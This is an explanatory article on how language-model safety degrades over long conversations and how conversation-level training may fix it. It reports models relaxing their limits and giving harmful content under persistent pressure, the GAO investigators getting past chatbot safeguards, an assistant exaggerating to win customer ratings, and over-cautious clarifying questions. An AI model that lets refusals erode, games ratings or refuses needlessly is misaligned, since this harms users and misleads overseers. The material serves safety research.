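If a model has a 2% chance of failing at each turn, it gets through the first turn safely 98% of the time, the first two 96% of the time, and all 20 about 67% of the time, which leaves about a 33% chance of at least one failure. Over 50 turns, that chance would be about 64%. To keep the risk below 5% over 20 turns, a developer would need to cut the failure rate per turn to about 0.26%.

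A model that fails on 2% of the prompts in a safety test doesn't necessarily meet the condition for this calculation. Most messages in most chats carry no risk, and a user who gives up after the first refusal never reaches turn 20. Failures may also cluster. If 2% of harmful goals got past the model immediately and the other 98% never did, however long the user kept trying, the test result and the risk over 20 turns would both be 2%.

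The calculation therefore applies best to a determined user who keeps finding new ways to ask. For that user, a test of single requests understates the risk even if the model is no weaker late in the conversation than early on. The same arithmetic applies however the developer trained the model. Rewarding whole conversations could lower p, but any small risk that remained would still add up over repeated requests.

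### When safety learned on single requests carries over

Li and colleagues also prove a positive result, which sets out when safety training on single requests does limit the harm in a conversation. It starts from the probability that the model's next token will be an unsafe one. The theorem assumes that every unsafe reply contains at least one such token. The bound is:

trajectory risk after training ≤ [1 − ρ × (1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] × B + L

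The example values below are invented:

| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting risk, B | The original model's unsafe probabilities, added up over the points that the trained model reaches under attack | 2 |
| Coverage, ρ | The share of B at points that match a training example with the same harmful intent, where training worked | 0.8 |
| Suppression, Δ | How much training reduced the unsafe probability in the matching examples | 3 (about 20 times lower) |
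| Transfer slack, ε | How much the unsafe probability can differ between a training example and the matching point in a conversation | 0.5 (up to 1.65 times) |
| Leakage, L | Any increase in unsafe probability at points with no match | 0.1 |

With these values, the expected number of unsafe replies is at most about 0.72. The chance of at least one unsafe reply can't exceed this number, so it is at most about 72%. This guarantee is weak, even though training made the unsafe tokens 20 times less likely in the matching examples.

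Suppression lowers the bound only if it is larger than the slack. The slack counts twice because the proof carries two probabilities over from the training example to the conversation, one for the original model and one for the trained model. If ε were 1.5, the slack would cancel the suppression, and the bound would be no lower than the starting risk.

Coverage limits how much suppression can reduce the risk. Even if training removed the unsafe tokens from the matching examples altogether, the other 20% of the starting risk would remain, along with the leakage, and the bound would be 0.5.

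Coverage depends on the intent a conversation conveys, not on its wording. A blunt request for a network of fake citizens could count as a match for the fourth task in the influence campaign, because by then the history shows what the user wants. It wouldn't match the first task, because the user has revealed nothing yet. Requiring a closer match reduces the slack, but fewer points in a conversation will have a match.

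Developers can't yet use the theorem to work out how safe a particular model is, because Li and colleagues don't report estimates of coverage or slack. B also uses the original model's probabilities at points that the trained model reaches, so a bound below B doesn't prove that the trained model is safer than the original was in its own conversations. In practice, though, the paper's proposed training method lowered the success of multi-turn attacks without using any multi-turn data, so at least some safety does carry over to longer conversations.

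### Safety over 51 replies

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured what happens when a user keeps pursuing the same harmful request. They tested three models with public weights: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. They used two opening requests, one for medical advice that should come from a professional and one for dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played the user, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

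The study measures conversation length by depth, the number of messages from both sides after the opening request. Depth 11 is therefore the model's 6th reply, and depth 101 is its 51st.

For the shorter conversations, the model wrote two replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two responses to each, and both sides kept branching this way until there were 2,048 versions of the 6th reply. The researchers repeated this ten times for each model and request. Branching to depth 101 would have been impossible, so for the longer conversations they followed 2,500 separate paths for each model and request.

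The table shows the share of replies that the classifier labelled safe:

| Model | Request | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

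The share began to fall at around depth 3 or 4, roughly the second reply, and then declined more gradually. The simulated user only had to persist, without using an optimised attack or any special encoding.

Having more chances to fail can't explain this pattern by itself, because each figure is the share of replies at that point that were safe, not the share of conversations with no unsafe replies so far. Conversations continued after an unsafe reply. If every reply had a constant 10% risk of being unsafe, the share would stay at 90% through the 51st reply. Here the risk per reply rose, so a calculation based on the first reply's failure rate would have badly underestimated the later risk.

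The study used only two opening requests, so it can show that such a decline happens, but not how common it is. The simulated user had the same abilities as the model it was attacking. A skilled person might have succeeded sooner, and an ordinary one might have given up. The safe and unsafe labels also don't measure severity, so an overly specific answer about medication counts the same as usable instructions for a weapon.

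### What could explain the decline

Training that rewards one reply at a time does not by itself explain the decline. A dangerous 51st reply is bad enough to deserve a low score on its own, so this training would have discouraged it if developers had included long histories of this kind and used a competent judge. Judging a longer span would matter more for earlier replies that were acceptable in themselves but made the dangerous one more likely.

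Missing training data is therefore at least as plausible a cause. A model that has practised refusing mostly in its first reply may not have learned to refuse after 20 rounds of pressure. Anthropic's 2022 assistant had a similar gap after the first exchange. Covariate shift could add to the problem if another model wrote the training histories. A developer could address both problems with better histories, without changing how much of the conversation the reward covers. Salmani and Lewis tested finished models and didn't vary their training, so their results can't separate these causes.

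Models may also stay consistent with what they have already said. Once a reply concedes a little, the next reply continues a conversation in which the assistant was already helping. Dai and Patel's experiments support this, because examples of past compliance with harmful requests made models more likely to comply again, even after preference training.

Salmani and Lewis found a pattern that also fits this explanation. Beyond depths 30 to 40, the classifier labelled around half or more of the simulated user's messages safe, but the share of safe replies stayed lower and fell further near the end. If the replies depended only on how harmful the latest message looked, they should have become safer as the messages did. However, Salmani and Lewis recognise that a message such as "carry on with the next part" can look harmless and still pursue the original goal.

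Researchers could test this directly by taking a conversation at depth 31, replacing the model's earlier concessions with refusals, and keeping the user's messages as close to the originals as possible. If the next reply became safer, the concessions would be at least part of the cause.

Models may also make poor use of long histories. An early refusal or a clear statement of harmful intent could lose influence after thousands more words. This might contribute to the slow decline between the 6th reply and the 51st. But it does not explain the steep early drop well, because that drop began when the history contained only a few messages.

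The simulated user may also have learned from each reply which objections the model raises, and avoided them in the next message. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, which found that varying a single-turn attack recovers much of the advantage of multi-turn attacks. So part of the apparent weakness in long conversations may come from the number and variety of attempts. This matters most in tests that count an attack as successful if any reply is unsafe. It matters less for Salmani and Lewis's figures, because extra attempts don't lower the share of safe replies at a given depth unless the later attempts are also better.

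Finally, some of the decline may come from the classifier. If it reads the whole conversation, 50 hostile exchanges could make it more likely to label a vague or partly compliant reply unsafe. Such errors would create a downward trend only if they became more common as the conversation grew longer. Salmani and Lewis mention comparing these labels with labels based on each turn alone, but they don't give the results, and they leave checks with other classifiers and human reviewers to future work.

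None of these measurements isolates the effect of how much of a conversation the reward covers. To do that, researchers would need to train two copies of a model on the same conversations with the same judge, rewarding single replies in one copy and whole conversations in the other, and then test both under the same pressure.

### Long conversations with deployed chatbots

OpenAI has acknowledged a similar decline in ChatGPT. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), it wrote that the chatbot's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. Because OpenAI has access to real conversations, its statement is useful evidence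 that the problem isn't confined to small models and simulated users. But OpenAI didn't publish a failure rate or identify a cause.

Two months later, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations. The test conversations were based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail on them. OpenAI also had clinicians rate replies about mental health, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. If experts disagree this often about individual replies, no single safety score for these conversations can be very precise.

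By May 2026, OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to recognise warning signs that emerge over a conversation and to use them when interpreting a later request, according to its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, which are short, temporary notes about earlier chats that ChatGPT uses only when there is a serious safety concern. The summaries provide context that a new chat would otherwise lack, such as a worrying conversation the day before a request that looks innocent by itself.

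In OpenAI's tests on long single conversations, safe responses increased by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The company doesn't give the starting rates, so the size of the remaining problem is unclear. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the new training rewards single replies or whole conversations. The gains show that developers can reduce the problem, but not that they need to reward whole conversations to do so.

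In Anthropic's September 2026 system card, Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower on whole conversations than on single requests, though the two tests are only roughly comparable. On single requests about suicide and self-harm, it avoided facilitating harm 99.3% of the time without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a chat. In multi-turn tests, it behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 60% of conversations (±14 points). On child safety, the figures were 99.9% and 84%. Four other recent Claude models scored between 54% and 69% on the suicide and self-harm conversations, with overlapping margins of error, so there is no clear trend from one model to the next.

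The drop from 99.3% to 60% probably has more than one cause. If every reply had a 0.7% chance of failing, about 93% of ten-reply conversations would contain no failure, and that share would fall to 60% only after about 73 replies. Unless the test conversations were very long, having more chances to fail can't explain the whole drop. Either the replies got worse as the conversations went on or the multi-turn test was stricter.

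The single-request score depends on whether the reply facilitated harm, while the multi-turn score depends on whether the model behaved appropriately throughout the conversation. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, or reinforced a user's fears about seeking help, though the same replies also discouraged self-harm and directed the user towards human support. A conversation judged inappropriate in the multi-turn test may therefore be much less dangerous than one in which the model explains a method of self-harm.

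With the system prompt used on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the score for suicide and self-harm conversations rose to 94%. The model can therefore handle most of these conversations well when it has the right instructions, so its low score is less likely to be due to an inability to follow a long history. However, Anthropic wrote some of the instructions to correct behaviours its reviewers had found, so the improvement may not carry over to other kinds of long conversation.

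Reviewers in other areas saw two problems that single requests wouldn't reveal. The model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set. In one election test, the simulated user kept rewording a request for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model kept refusing but also described how someone could put such a list together. A judge that checked only whether each reply refused would have passed all of them.

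Anthropic considers these problems limited. In the multi-turn tests, the model still declined the most harmful steps. In the influence tests, it helped with a campaign's legitimate messaging but refused to disguise accounts as independent people. However, the company lists sustaining a judgement over a long conversation as an area for improvement.

A US government investigation also found that an initial refusal may not last. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published that November, the investigators' prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals and suspended accounts. The investigators got past them, and in less than 12 hours each chatbot had produced information that could help someone plan an attack.

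GAO's published summary doesn't establish that persistence made the difference. GAO attributes the result to "common safeguard-bypassing techniques" and doesn't separate their effect from that of continuing the conversation. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the investigation, reports that prewritten prompts failed on all four platforms and that the investigators then improvised follow-ups based on each chatbot's answers. Brinsa also reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies and judged that only three fell short of its current policy. The replies may have been harmful mainly in combination, but three bad replies could also have been enough on their own.

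## Training methods that reward the whole conversation

To reward a whole conversation, a developer has to train every reply in it using one judgement made at the end, even though that judgement doesn't identify which replies helped.

Training on many chats solves much of this problem. Suppose a model opens the dinner chat with a menu half the time and with a question about diets the other half. As in the earlier example, 40% of the menu chats and 90% of the question chats succeed. A success scores 1 and a failure 0, so the average score is 0.65. After each chat, the developer subtracts this average from the chat's score and uses the result to adjust all the model's replies in that chat, making them more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

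A single chat can adjust the model in the wrong direction. For example, a menu that happens to suit everyone gets a boost of 0.35. But over many chats, the adjustment averages +0.25 for the question and −0.25 for the menu, so the model learns to ask, although nobody judged the question itself. If the model signs off with "Enjoy your evening!" equally often in good and bad chats, the adjustments to that phrase roughly cancel out.

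### Comparing finished conversations

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* introduced an algorithm called multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO). A judge reads two complete conversations that begin with the same prompt and picks the better one.

Standard RLHF would turn these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. But a judge might prefer chat A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. MTPO avoids scores and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. It does this through self-play, in which the current policy produces two conversations from the same opening and a preference model estimates how likely each is to be the better one.

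MTPO needs its own version of the Q-value. Leaving out the penalty for drifting from the starting model, it is:

Q(s, y) = the average probability that the finished conversation beats one from the comparison policy, if the model gives reply y after history s and then continues

The comparison conversation starts from the opening prompt, not from s, so the method can evaluate the earlier turns, which final-turn comparisons can't do. If the model has already let the user buy lamb, any next reply has a low Q-value, because the conversation will probably lose to one where the model began by asking about diets.

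A second network learns to predict how well the conversation will turn out from each point, and training makes replies more likely when they lead to better results than predicted. A simplified version that treats each situation separately provably converges to the equilibrium, but the version for language models is an approximation.

They tested it on Education Dialogue, a simulated task in which one model plays a teacher and another plays a student with a preferred way of learning, such as class discussion. The teacher doesn't know this preference at the start. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the original conversations and supplied the preferences. The teacher was a small T5 model with 770 million or 3 billion parameters.

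The researchers compared whole-conversation training with two kinds of single-turn RLHF. In one, an AI judge compared two replies by their expected effect on the rest of the conversation. In the other, the researchers continued the conversation to its end from each reply before the judge chose between them. The table shows how often an AI judge, Flan-T5 XL, preferred each whole-conversation method to the alternatives. MTPO-τ is a variant that plays against a blend of the current policy and the starting model.

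| Method | Against single-turn RLHF, judge predicts the effect | Against single-turn RLHF, judge sees the endings | Against multi-turn RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF | 60% | 59% | – |
| MTPO | 61% | 60% | 57% |
| MTPO-τ | 65% | 63% | 59% |

Asking the judge to think ahead was therefore not enough to match whole-conversation training, at least with an AI judge. Showing it the endings didn't help either. The researchers suggest these judgements become outdated as training changes the policy that continues the conversation.

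With Gemini Ultra as the judge, the larger MTPO-τ model beat single-turn RLHF at least 93% of the time, and the smaller one beat it 72% of the time. But Gemini also supplied the training preferences, so these win rates mostly measure how well the models learned Gemini's preferences about teaching, and no one tested what a student had learned.

A second task, Car Dealer, had an explicit reward, the price at which the model sold a car. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the price scored 58.4. MTPO learned only from judgments of which of two conversations was better, and scored 57.1 with exact comparisons and 58.6 with a learned preference model. Multi-turn RLHF scored 53.2. Comparing finished conversations can therefore provide nearly as much useful information as the price. The experiment had no single-turn version, so it can't show how much rewarding the whole conversation helped.

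### Branching a conversation at one reply

REFUEL, the algorithm from Gao and colleagues, gets more specific information from each judgement by comparing two conversations that share a history. One round works like this:

1. The current policy talks to a simulated user for up to five exchanges, starting from a stored prompt.
2. The algorithm picks one of the policy's replies at random. Call the reply y and the history before it s.
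3. The policy writes a different reply, y′, to the same history, and the conversation continues from there to the same length as the original.
4. A reward model scores both finished conversations, giving R and R′.
5. Training adjusts the policy's relative preference for y and y′ to match the difference between the scores.

The last step minimises this loss over many such pairs:

loss = [(1/η) × (ln(π_new(y|s) / π_old(y|s)) − ln(π_new(y′|s) / π_old(y′|s))) − (R − R′)]²

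Each logarithm measures how much the update has changed the probability of that reply. The number η sets how far the policy moves for a given difference in reward.

The difference R − R′ is useful because its average is the gap between the Q-values of y and y′. The current policy wrote everything after the branch, so R is one random sample of how conversations turn out after y, and the average of such samples is the Q-value of y. The same holds for R′ and y′. A squared loss is smallest when the prediction equals the average of its targets, so random variation between individual conversations averages out. Any effect of the shared history cancels in the subtraction, so REFUEL doesn't need MTPO's second network to predict how well the conversation was going.

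In the dinner chat, suppose η = 2 and the policy opens with the menu 80% of the time and the question 20% of the time. In one pair, the question leads to success (R = 1) and the menu to failure (R′ = 0). Before the update, both logarithms are zero, so the loss is (0 − 1)² = 1. The update would have to raise the log-odds of the question by 2 to bring the loss for this pair to zero.

Other pairs turn out differently. If the question succeeds 90% of the time and the menu 40%, the question wins in 54% of pairs, the menu wins in 4%, and 42% are ties. The average difference is 0.54 − 0.04 = 0.5, so the best overall fit raises the log-odds of asking by 2 × 0.5 = 1. That multiplies the odds by about 2.7, from 0.25 to 0.68, and raises the probability from 20% to about 40%. The new policy then generates conversations for the next round.

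The method can compare only replies that the policy sometimes writes, so a model that almost never asks questions will produce almost no pairs that could show the value of asking. Similarly, Gao and colleagues' theory guarantees that REFUEL can compete with any policy whose behaviour the training conversations cover, but not necessarily with the best possible policy.

Their main experiment comes close to the controlled comparison that was missing from the safety studies, although it measures quality and not safety. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B with REFUEL and with versions of REBEL, a single-turn method that uses the same kind of regression. Llama 3.1 70B played the user. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model to the original one after each exchange:

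| Histories in training | Reward covers | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | Last reply | 60.0% | 51.2% | 51.6% | 46.4% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Policy's own | Last reply | 55.2% | 51.6% | 54.2% | 52.4% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Stored | Rest of conversation | 58.3% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 51.0% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Policy's own (REFUEL) | Rest of conversation | 55.2% | 53.4% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

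Training on the policy's own histories and rewarding the rest of the conversation each added about 2.7 points on average, and together they added about 5. So covariate shift mattered roughly as much as the span of the reward. With 500 test conversations, each individual figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, and the differences at any one exchange are less reliable than the overall pattern.

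REFUEL did worse than some of the other methods at the first exchange. That could be chance, or it could be because REFUEL learned to open in ways that help later in the conversation. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B, which had ordinary preference training, did better than the REFUEL model in the first three exchanges and slightly worse in the fourth and fifth.

Gao and colleagues also tested REFUEL with user messages fixed in advance. On Anthropic's dialogues, REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons with the original model, while training on the last reply with the policy's own histories won 80.2%. On UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks, REFUEL won 79.6% and last-reply training won 73.4%. Better clarifying questions probably don't explain these gains, because a question can't draw out new information when the next message is already fixed. Rewarding the rest of the conversation from stored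 histories won only 34.4% on UltraInteract, so rewarding later turns can make a model worse when the histories aren't its own.

REFUEL used an existing reward model to score finished conversations. Such a model may be bad at judging everything before the final reply, which is the problem Li and colleagues tried to fix with *MUSIC*.

### Looking ahead to score one reply

A developer can also simulate what happens after a reply, turn the result into a score for that reply, and then use ordinary single-reply training. In CollabLLM, Wu and colleagues score a reply by sampling several possible continuations and averaging this reward over them:

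reward = task success − length penalty + an AI judge's rating of the interaction

To save computation, the simulation stops after a fixed number of further exchanges. The researchers found that simulating two exchanges ahead balanced performance and computation well.

One of the paper's examples closely resembles the dinner chat. A user asks for code that splits a text file into words, without giving details. One reply gives complete code but makes several unrequested choices, such as deleting common words. Another asks what the user wants. An AI judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the complete code, while a measure of immediate task success gave both replies zero. When the scoring looked ahead two or three exchanges, the question scored much higher.

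The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B against users played by GPT-4o-mini. Compared with the original model under instructions to ask questions, a version trained with DPO on freshly simulated conversations improved these results:

| Task | Prompted model | CollabLLM (online DPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a target document | 35.0% | 36.8% |
| Code that passed its tests | 11.0% | 13.0% |
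| Correct mathematics answers | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues report an 18.5% improvement in task performance, which is the average of the three relative gains in the table. The absolute gains were only a few points. A better test of looking ahead is their comparison with versions that used the same reward components but no simulated future. On document editing, the look-ahead versions did better in task performance, efficiency and interactivity.

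CollabLLM also helped real people. In a study with 201 participants who wrote documents with an assistant, it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. As the conversation went on, participants rated CollabLLM higher and the ordinary model lower. But the study didn't include an assistant trained on immediate rewards, so the look-ahead may not explain all of the gain.

CollabLLM also asked too many clarifying questions. On a separate set of questions about short passages, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. Some participants in the writing study complained that it asked for information they had already given.

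Zhang and colleagues improved clarifying questions by using labels based on final answers, but had the same difficulty deciding when to ask. Their method simulates several users who type the same question but want different answers, and favours the reply that satisfies the most users. If a direct answer and a clarifying question satisfy the same number, it favours the direct answer to discourage unnecessary questions.

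Training on simulated futures taught a Llama 2 model what to ask much better than when to ask. A version that always asked a clarifying question reached an F1 score of 32.8. A version that could choose whether to ask did so 56% of the time and scored only 24.3, not far above the 21.1 of a model that always answered directly. Its choices about when to answer directly were correct 62% of the time, compared with 55% for random choices at the same rate. The method also covers only one clarifying exchange, so it can't teach a model to follow up on an unclear answer.

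Liang and colleagues' method, RLHS, trains the shopping assistant on feedback given after the conversation ends. A language model simulates how the purchase turned out before the simulated customer gives a rating. The assistant can raise the customer's expectations by exaggerating, but it can't change the product, so exaggeration no longer earns a better rating. According to the researchers' theory, this protection holds even if the simulated outcomes are sometimes wrong, provided that the assistant's claims don't influence them.

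Training on immediate feedback raised simulated satisfaction but left customers worse off, while training with hindsight improved both measures. In the study with real shoppers, hindsight cut the regret rate. That study also scored each shopper's decision, giving −1 for a purchase that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and 1 for the cheapest suitable product. Customers of the immediate-feedback assistant averaged −0.16, so on average they would have done better by buying nothing. Customers of the hindsight assistant averaged 0.43.

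The benefit extended somewhat beyond shopping. On a general test of avoiding made-up claims, hindsight training raised Llama 3 8B's score from 0.44 to 0.50, while immediate feedback lowered it to 0.43. But in RLHS, what happened could be worked out from a table of product features. Few conversations come with such a record, so a simulator would have to guess whether, for example, a piece of career advice turned out well.

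### Dividing credit between replies

The experiments with MTPO, REFUEL, CollabLLM and RLHS date from 2024 and 2025 and used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so their exact gains are a poor guide to how much these methods would help a current leading model. Much of the 2026 work has focused on dividing the credit for a conversation among its replies.

Several of these papers start from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which generates a group of conversations from the same opening and compares each final reward with the group's average. It then divides the difference by the spread of rewards in the group:

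advantage = (conversation's reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Every reply in a conversation gets the same advantage. *EIBench* (2026) points out that some replies to an upset user may calm them while others make things worse, and the final reward can't separate the two. The paper adds credit for each reply based on how the simulated user's mood changed right after it.

*Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) gives each reply its own advantage while keeping the average of those advantages equal to the conversation's advantage. Suppose a conversation's three replies score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, for an average of 0.6, in a group whose average is 0.5 and standard deviation is 0.1. The conversation's advantage is +1. Basic GRPO would apply +1 to all three replies, whereas the paper's method gives them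 +4, −3 and +2. Training then makes the weak second reply less likely, even though the conversation scored above the group's average.

This sharper credit can bring back the short-sightedness that whole-conversation training was meant to remove. Giving the middle reply −3 is a mistake if it was a clarifying question that looked weak at the time but made the last reply possible. Scores based on the user's mood have a similar weakness, since an honest answer may upset someone before it helps them.

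*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) treats the user's next reaction as evidence about what the model has just said, and combines it with the reward for completing the task. This takes little extra work because the reaction is already in the conversation, but it looks only one message ahead and can miss problems that appear later. For example, a user may be delighted with a suggested menu and only later learn that a guest is vegetarian.

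*MICA* (2026), a paper on emotional support, combines each reply's immediate reward with the rewards that follow it, so a good question can earn credit for leading to a better answer later. Those later rewards also depend on luck and on other replies, so the developer has to either accept more noise or count fewer of the later rewards.

In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate customers of an app, using one reward for the whole conversation and varying how strongly it affected each message. The model predicted whether a customer would leave contact details with 79.0% accuracy. Without the adjustment for individual messages, accuracy was 78.7%, though other measures of realism fell more clearly. Without multi-turn reinforcement learning, accuracy was 74.3%. Training over several turns therefore contributed far more to accuracy than adjusting the reward for each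 message. The experiment trained a simulated user, so the balance could differ for an assistant.

### The cost of labels and simulation

Whole-conversation training needs much more generated text for each comparison. If REFUEL branches a conversation of five exchanges at the third reply, the two versions together require eight replies from the policy and six messages from the simulated user. A single-turn pair from a stored history requires only two replies.

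Trying every alternative is infeasible because two options at each of ten replies would produce 1,024 conversations, even if the user always responded the same way. REFUEL avoids this by branching at one random reply, and CollabLLM by stopping its simulations early. MTPO's extra network avoids branching, but it uses memory and its errors can accumulate over long conversations.

Luck affects whether a conversation succeeds, so developers need to run more conversations to compare replies. The question and the menu have very different success rates, so a developer could tell which is better from a modest number of conversations. If two replies led to success 50% and 55% of the time, a developer would need about 760 pairs of conversations before the margin of error was as small as the gap between them. Reward models that give finer scores than pass or fail can reduce this number, but only if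 those scores reflect real differences in quality.

Human labels would be expensive too, since people take longer to compare conversations than replies. MTPO's preferences came from Gemini, and RLHS used Llama to play the human evaluator. REFUEL used a ready-made reward model, and CollabLLM combined automatic measures with an AI judge. None of the four methods used people's comparisons of finished conversations for training. That matters because in the *InterMT* study, AI judges agreed with people less often about whole conversations than about single turns.

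A shared history also makes replies easier to compare. *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* justifies comparing replies to the same dialogue on the grounds that many qualities of a spoken conversation are hard to rate on an absolute scale. Two conversations that diverged at the first reply may cover different things, which leaves a judge less to compare directly.

### How realistic simulated users are

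Nearly all these methods use a language model to play the user, and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) points out that the simulator determines which user behaviour the assistant encounters in training. A simulator that is too patient would make clarifying questions look better than they are. In the dinner example, the question succeeds 90% of the time if the user answers it. If half of real users left without answering, it would succeed only 45% of the time, barely better than the menu's 40%. If fewer than about 44% answered, the menu would be the better opening.

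Current simulators seem too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared the behaviour of 31 simulators with that of 451 people who carried out 165 tasks with AI agents. The simulators gave consistently more positive feedback than the people did. Training depends on differences between scores, so raising every score by the same amount would do little harm, but a simulator that is equally pleased with good and bad service removes those differences. More capable models were not reliably more realistic as users, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

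Chen and colleagues found even larger errors in how simulated customers make decisions. In their test set, 51% of real customers left their contact details. When general-purpose models played the same customers, the share ranged from 5.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 79.7% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. An assistant would rarely be rewarded in training with the Claude customer and usually be rewarded with the Doubao customer, almost regardless of what it said. Human judges identified the tested general-purpose models as simulated customers more than 98% of the time, partly because they wrote too neatly and cooperated too readily.

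Training on real conversations helped considerably. In simulations by the 7-billion-parameter TRACER model, 50.5% of customers left their details, and human judges could no longer tell its conversations from real ones. It still predicted the wrong decision for about one customer in five. Its training data came from customer service, so it may be much less realistic when simulating someone who is seeking medical advice or planning a dinner.

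*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) trains both sides of a simulated conversation with DPO instead of keeping the user fixed. This gives the assistant a changing partner, but the partner doesn't become more realistic unless something in its training ties it to real people. A policy can also learn to exploit a simulator's quirks. As a simpler precaution, Zhang and colleagues trained with one simulator and tested with another, so that a model couldn't score well just by suiting its training simulator.

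Imperfect simulators can still be useful. CollabLLM and RLHS both trained assistants with simulated users and then improved results for real people, which is stronger evidence than better results in simulation. Chen and colleagues also had people play customers for seven different assistants. Success rates with these people ranked the assistants almost the same way as success rates with the TRACER simulator (rank correlation 0.955). This supports using a well-trained simulator to compare existing assistants. Training is a harder test for a simulator, because the assistant keeps changing and may reach situations the simulator has never seen.

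## Training against harm that builds up over several turns

MTPO, REFUEL and CollabLLM mainly aim to make a model more helpful over a conversation. Researchers who want refusals to hold over a conversation have tried two strategies. Some train on multi-turn conversations in which the harm emerges gradually. Others still train on single requests but change how training treats the words within each reply. Single requests are much easier to collect, so if the second strategy works well enough, developers may not need conversation-level rewards for this problem.

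### Writing conversations that turn harmful

Few datasets contain conversations of this kind, so researchers mostly have AI models write them. In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for models that read images as well as text. They took single requests, each with an image, and had a language model expand each one into as many as ten user messages. Some of these sequences were harmless, some disguised a risky request, and some followed a known attack strategy. One AI model then played the user and adapted the messages to the conversation, while another wrote safe and helpful answers. The researchers kept a conversation only if its least safe reply passed a safety threshold and its replies were helpful on average.

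The model being trained first learned to imitate the answers in 12,934 of these conversations. It was then trained on 2,000 more with reinforcement learning. During this second stage, a tutor model scored each reply and wrote the next user message in response, so the attack adapted to the model's current weaknesses.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, also used models that read images. To build the dataset, one AI model planned an attack, a second carried it out and could generate images to help, and a third replied. The researchers kept only conversations that several AI judges all approved. The 11,270 conversations average four turns each. Training reuses them unchanged, so the attacker can't react to what the model being trained says.

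If every long conversation in the training data were harmful, a model could learn to refuse whenever a chat gets long. To prevent this, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, mixed conversations from five families of attack with an equal number of ordinary ones from a public chat dataset, matched to the attacks in surface form and number of turns. Length and format therefore don't reveal which conversations are harmful. The subjects can still differ, so a model could learn to refuse anything that sounds sensitive.

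### What the rewards cover

Hu and colleagues reward the whole conversation. The tutor's scores for safety, usefulness and faithfulness become one number between 0 and 1 for each reply, and then:

conversation reward = λ × lowest reply score + (1 − λ) × average reply score

Suppose λ is 0.5. Four replies that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.7, but the conversation's reward is only 0.4. Four replies that each score 0.7 have the same average and get a reward of 0.7. One bad reply therefore lowers the reward much more than it would lower a plain average. The tutor still has to notice the bad reply. If every reply in the influence campaign looked acceptable, the lowest score would be high too.

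Zhu and colleagues first teach the model to refuse with about 500 single-turn examples. They then add up safety and helpfulness scores over the turns, giving more weight to turns where the model is inconsistent. To find these, they generate eight attempts and calculate:

uncertainty of a turn = variance of its safety scores × e^(−average safety score)

If all eight attempts are equally safe at the first turn, the variance is zero and the turn gets no extra weight. If half refuse at the third turn and half help, that turn counts for more. The formula also fails to add weight to a turn where all eight attempts are equally harmful, because the variance is again zero.

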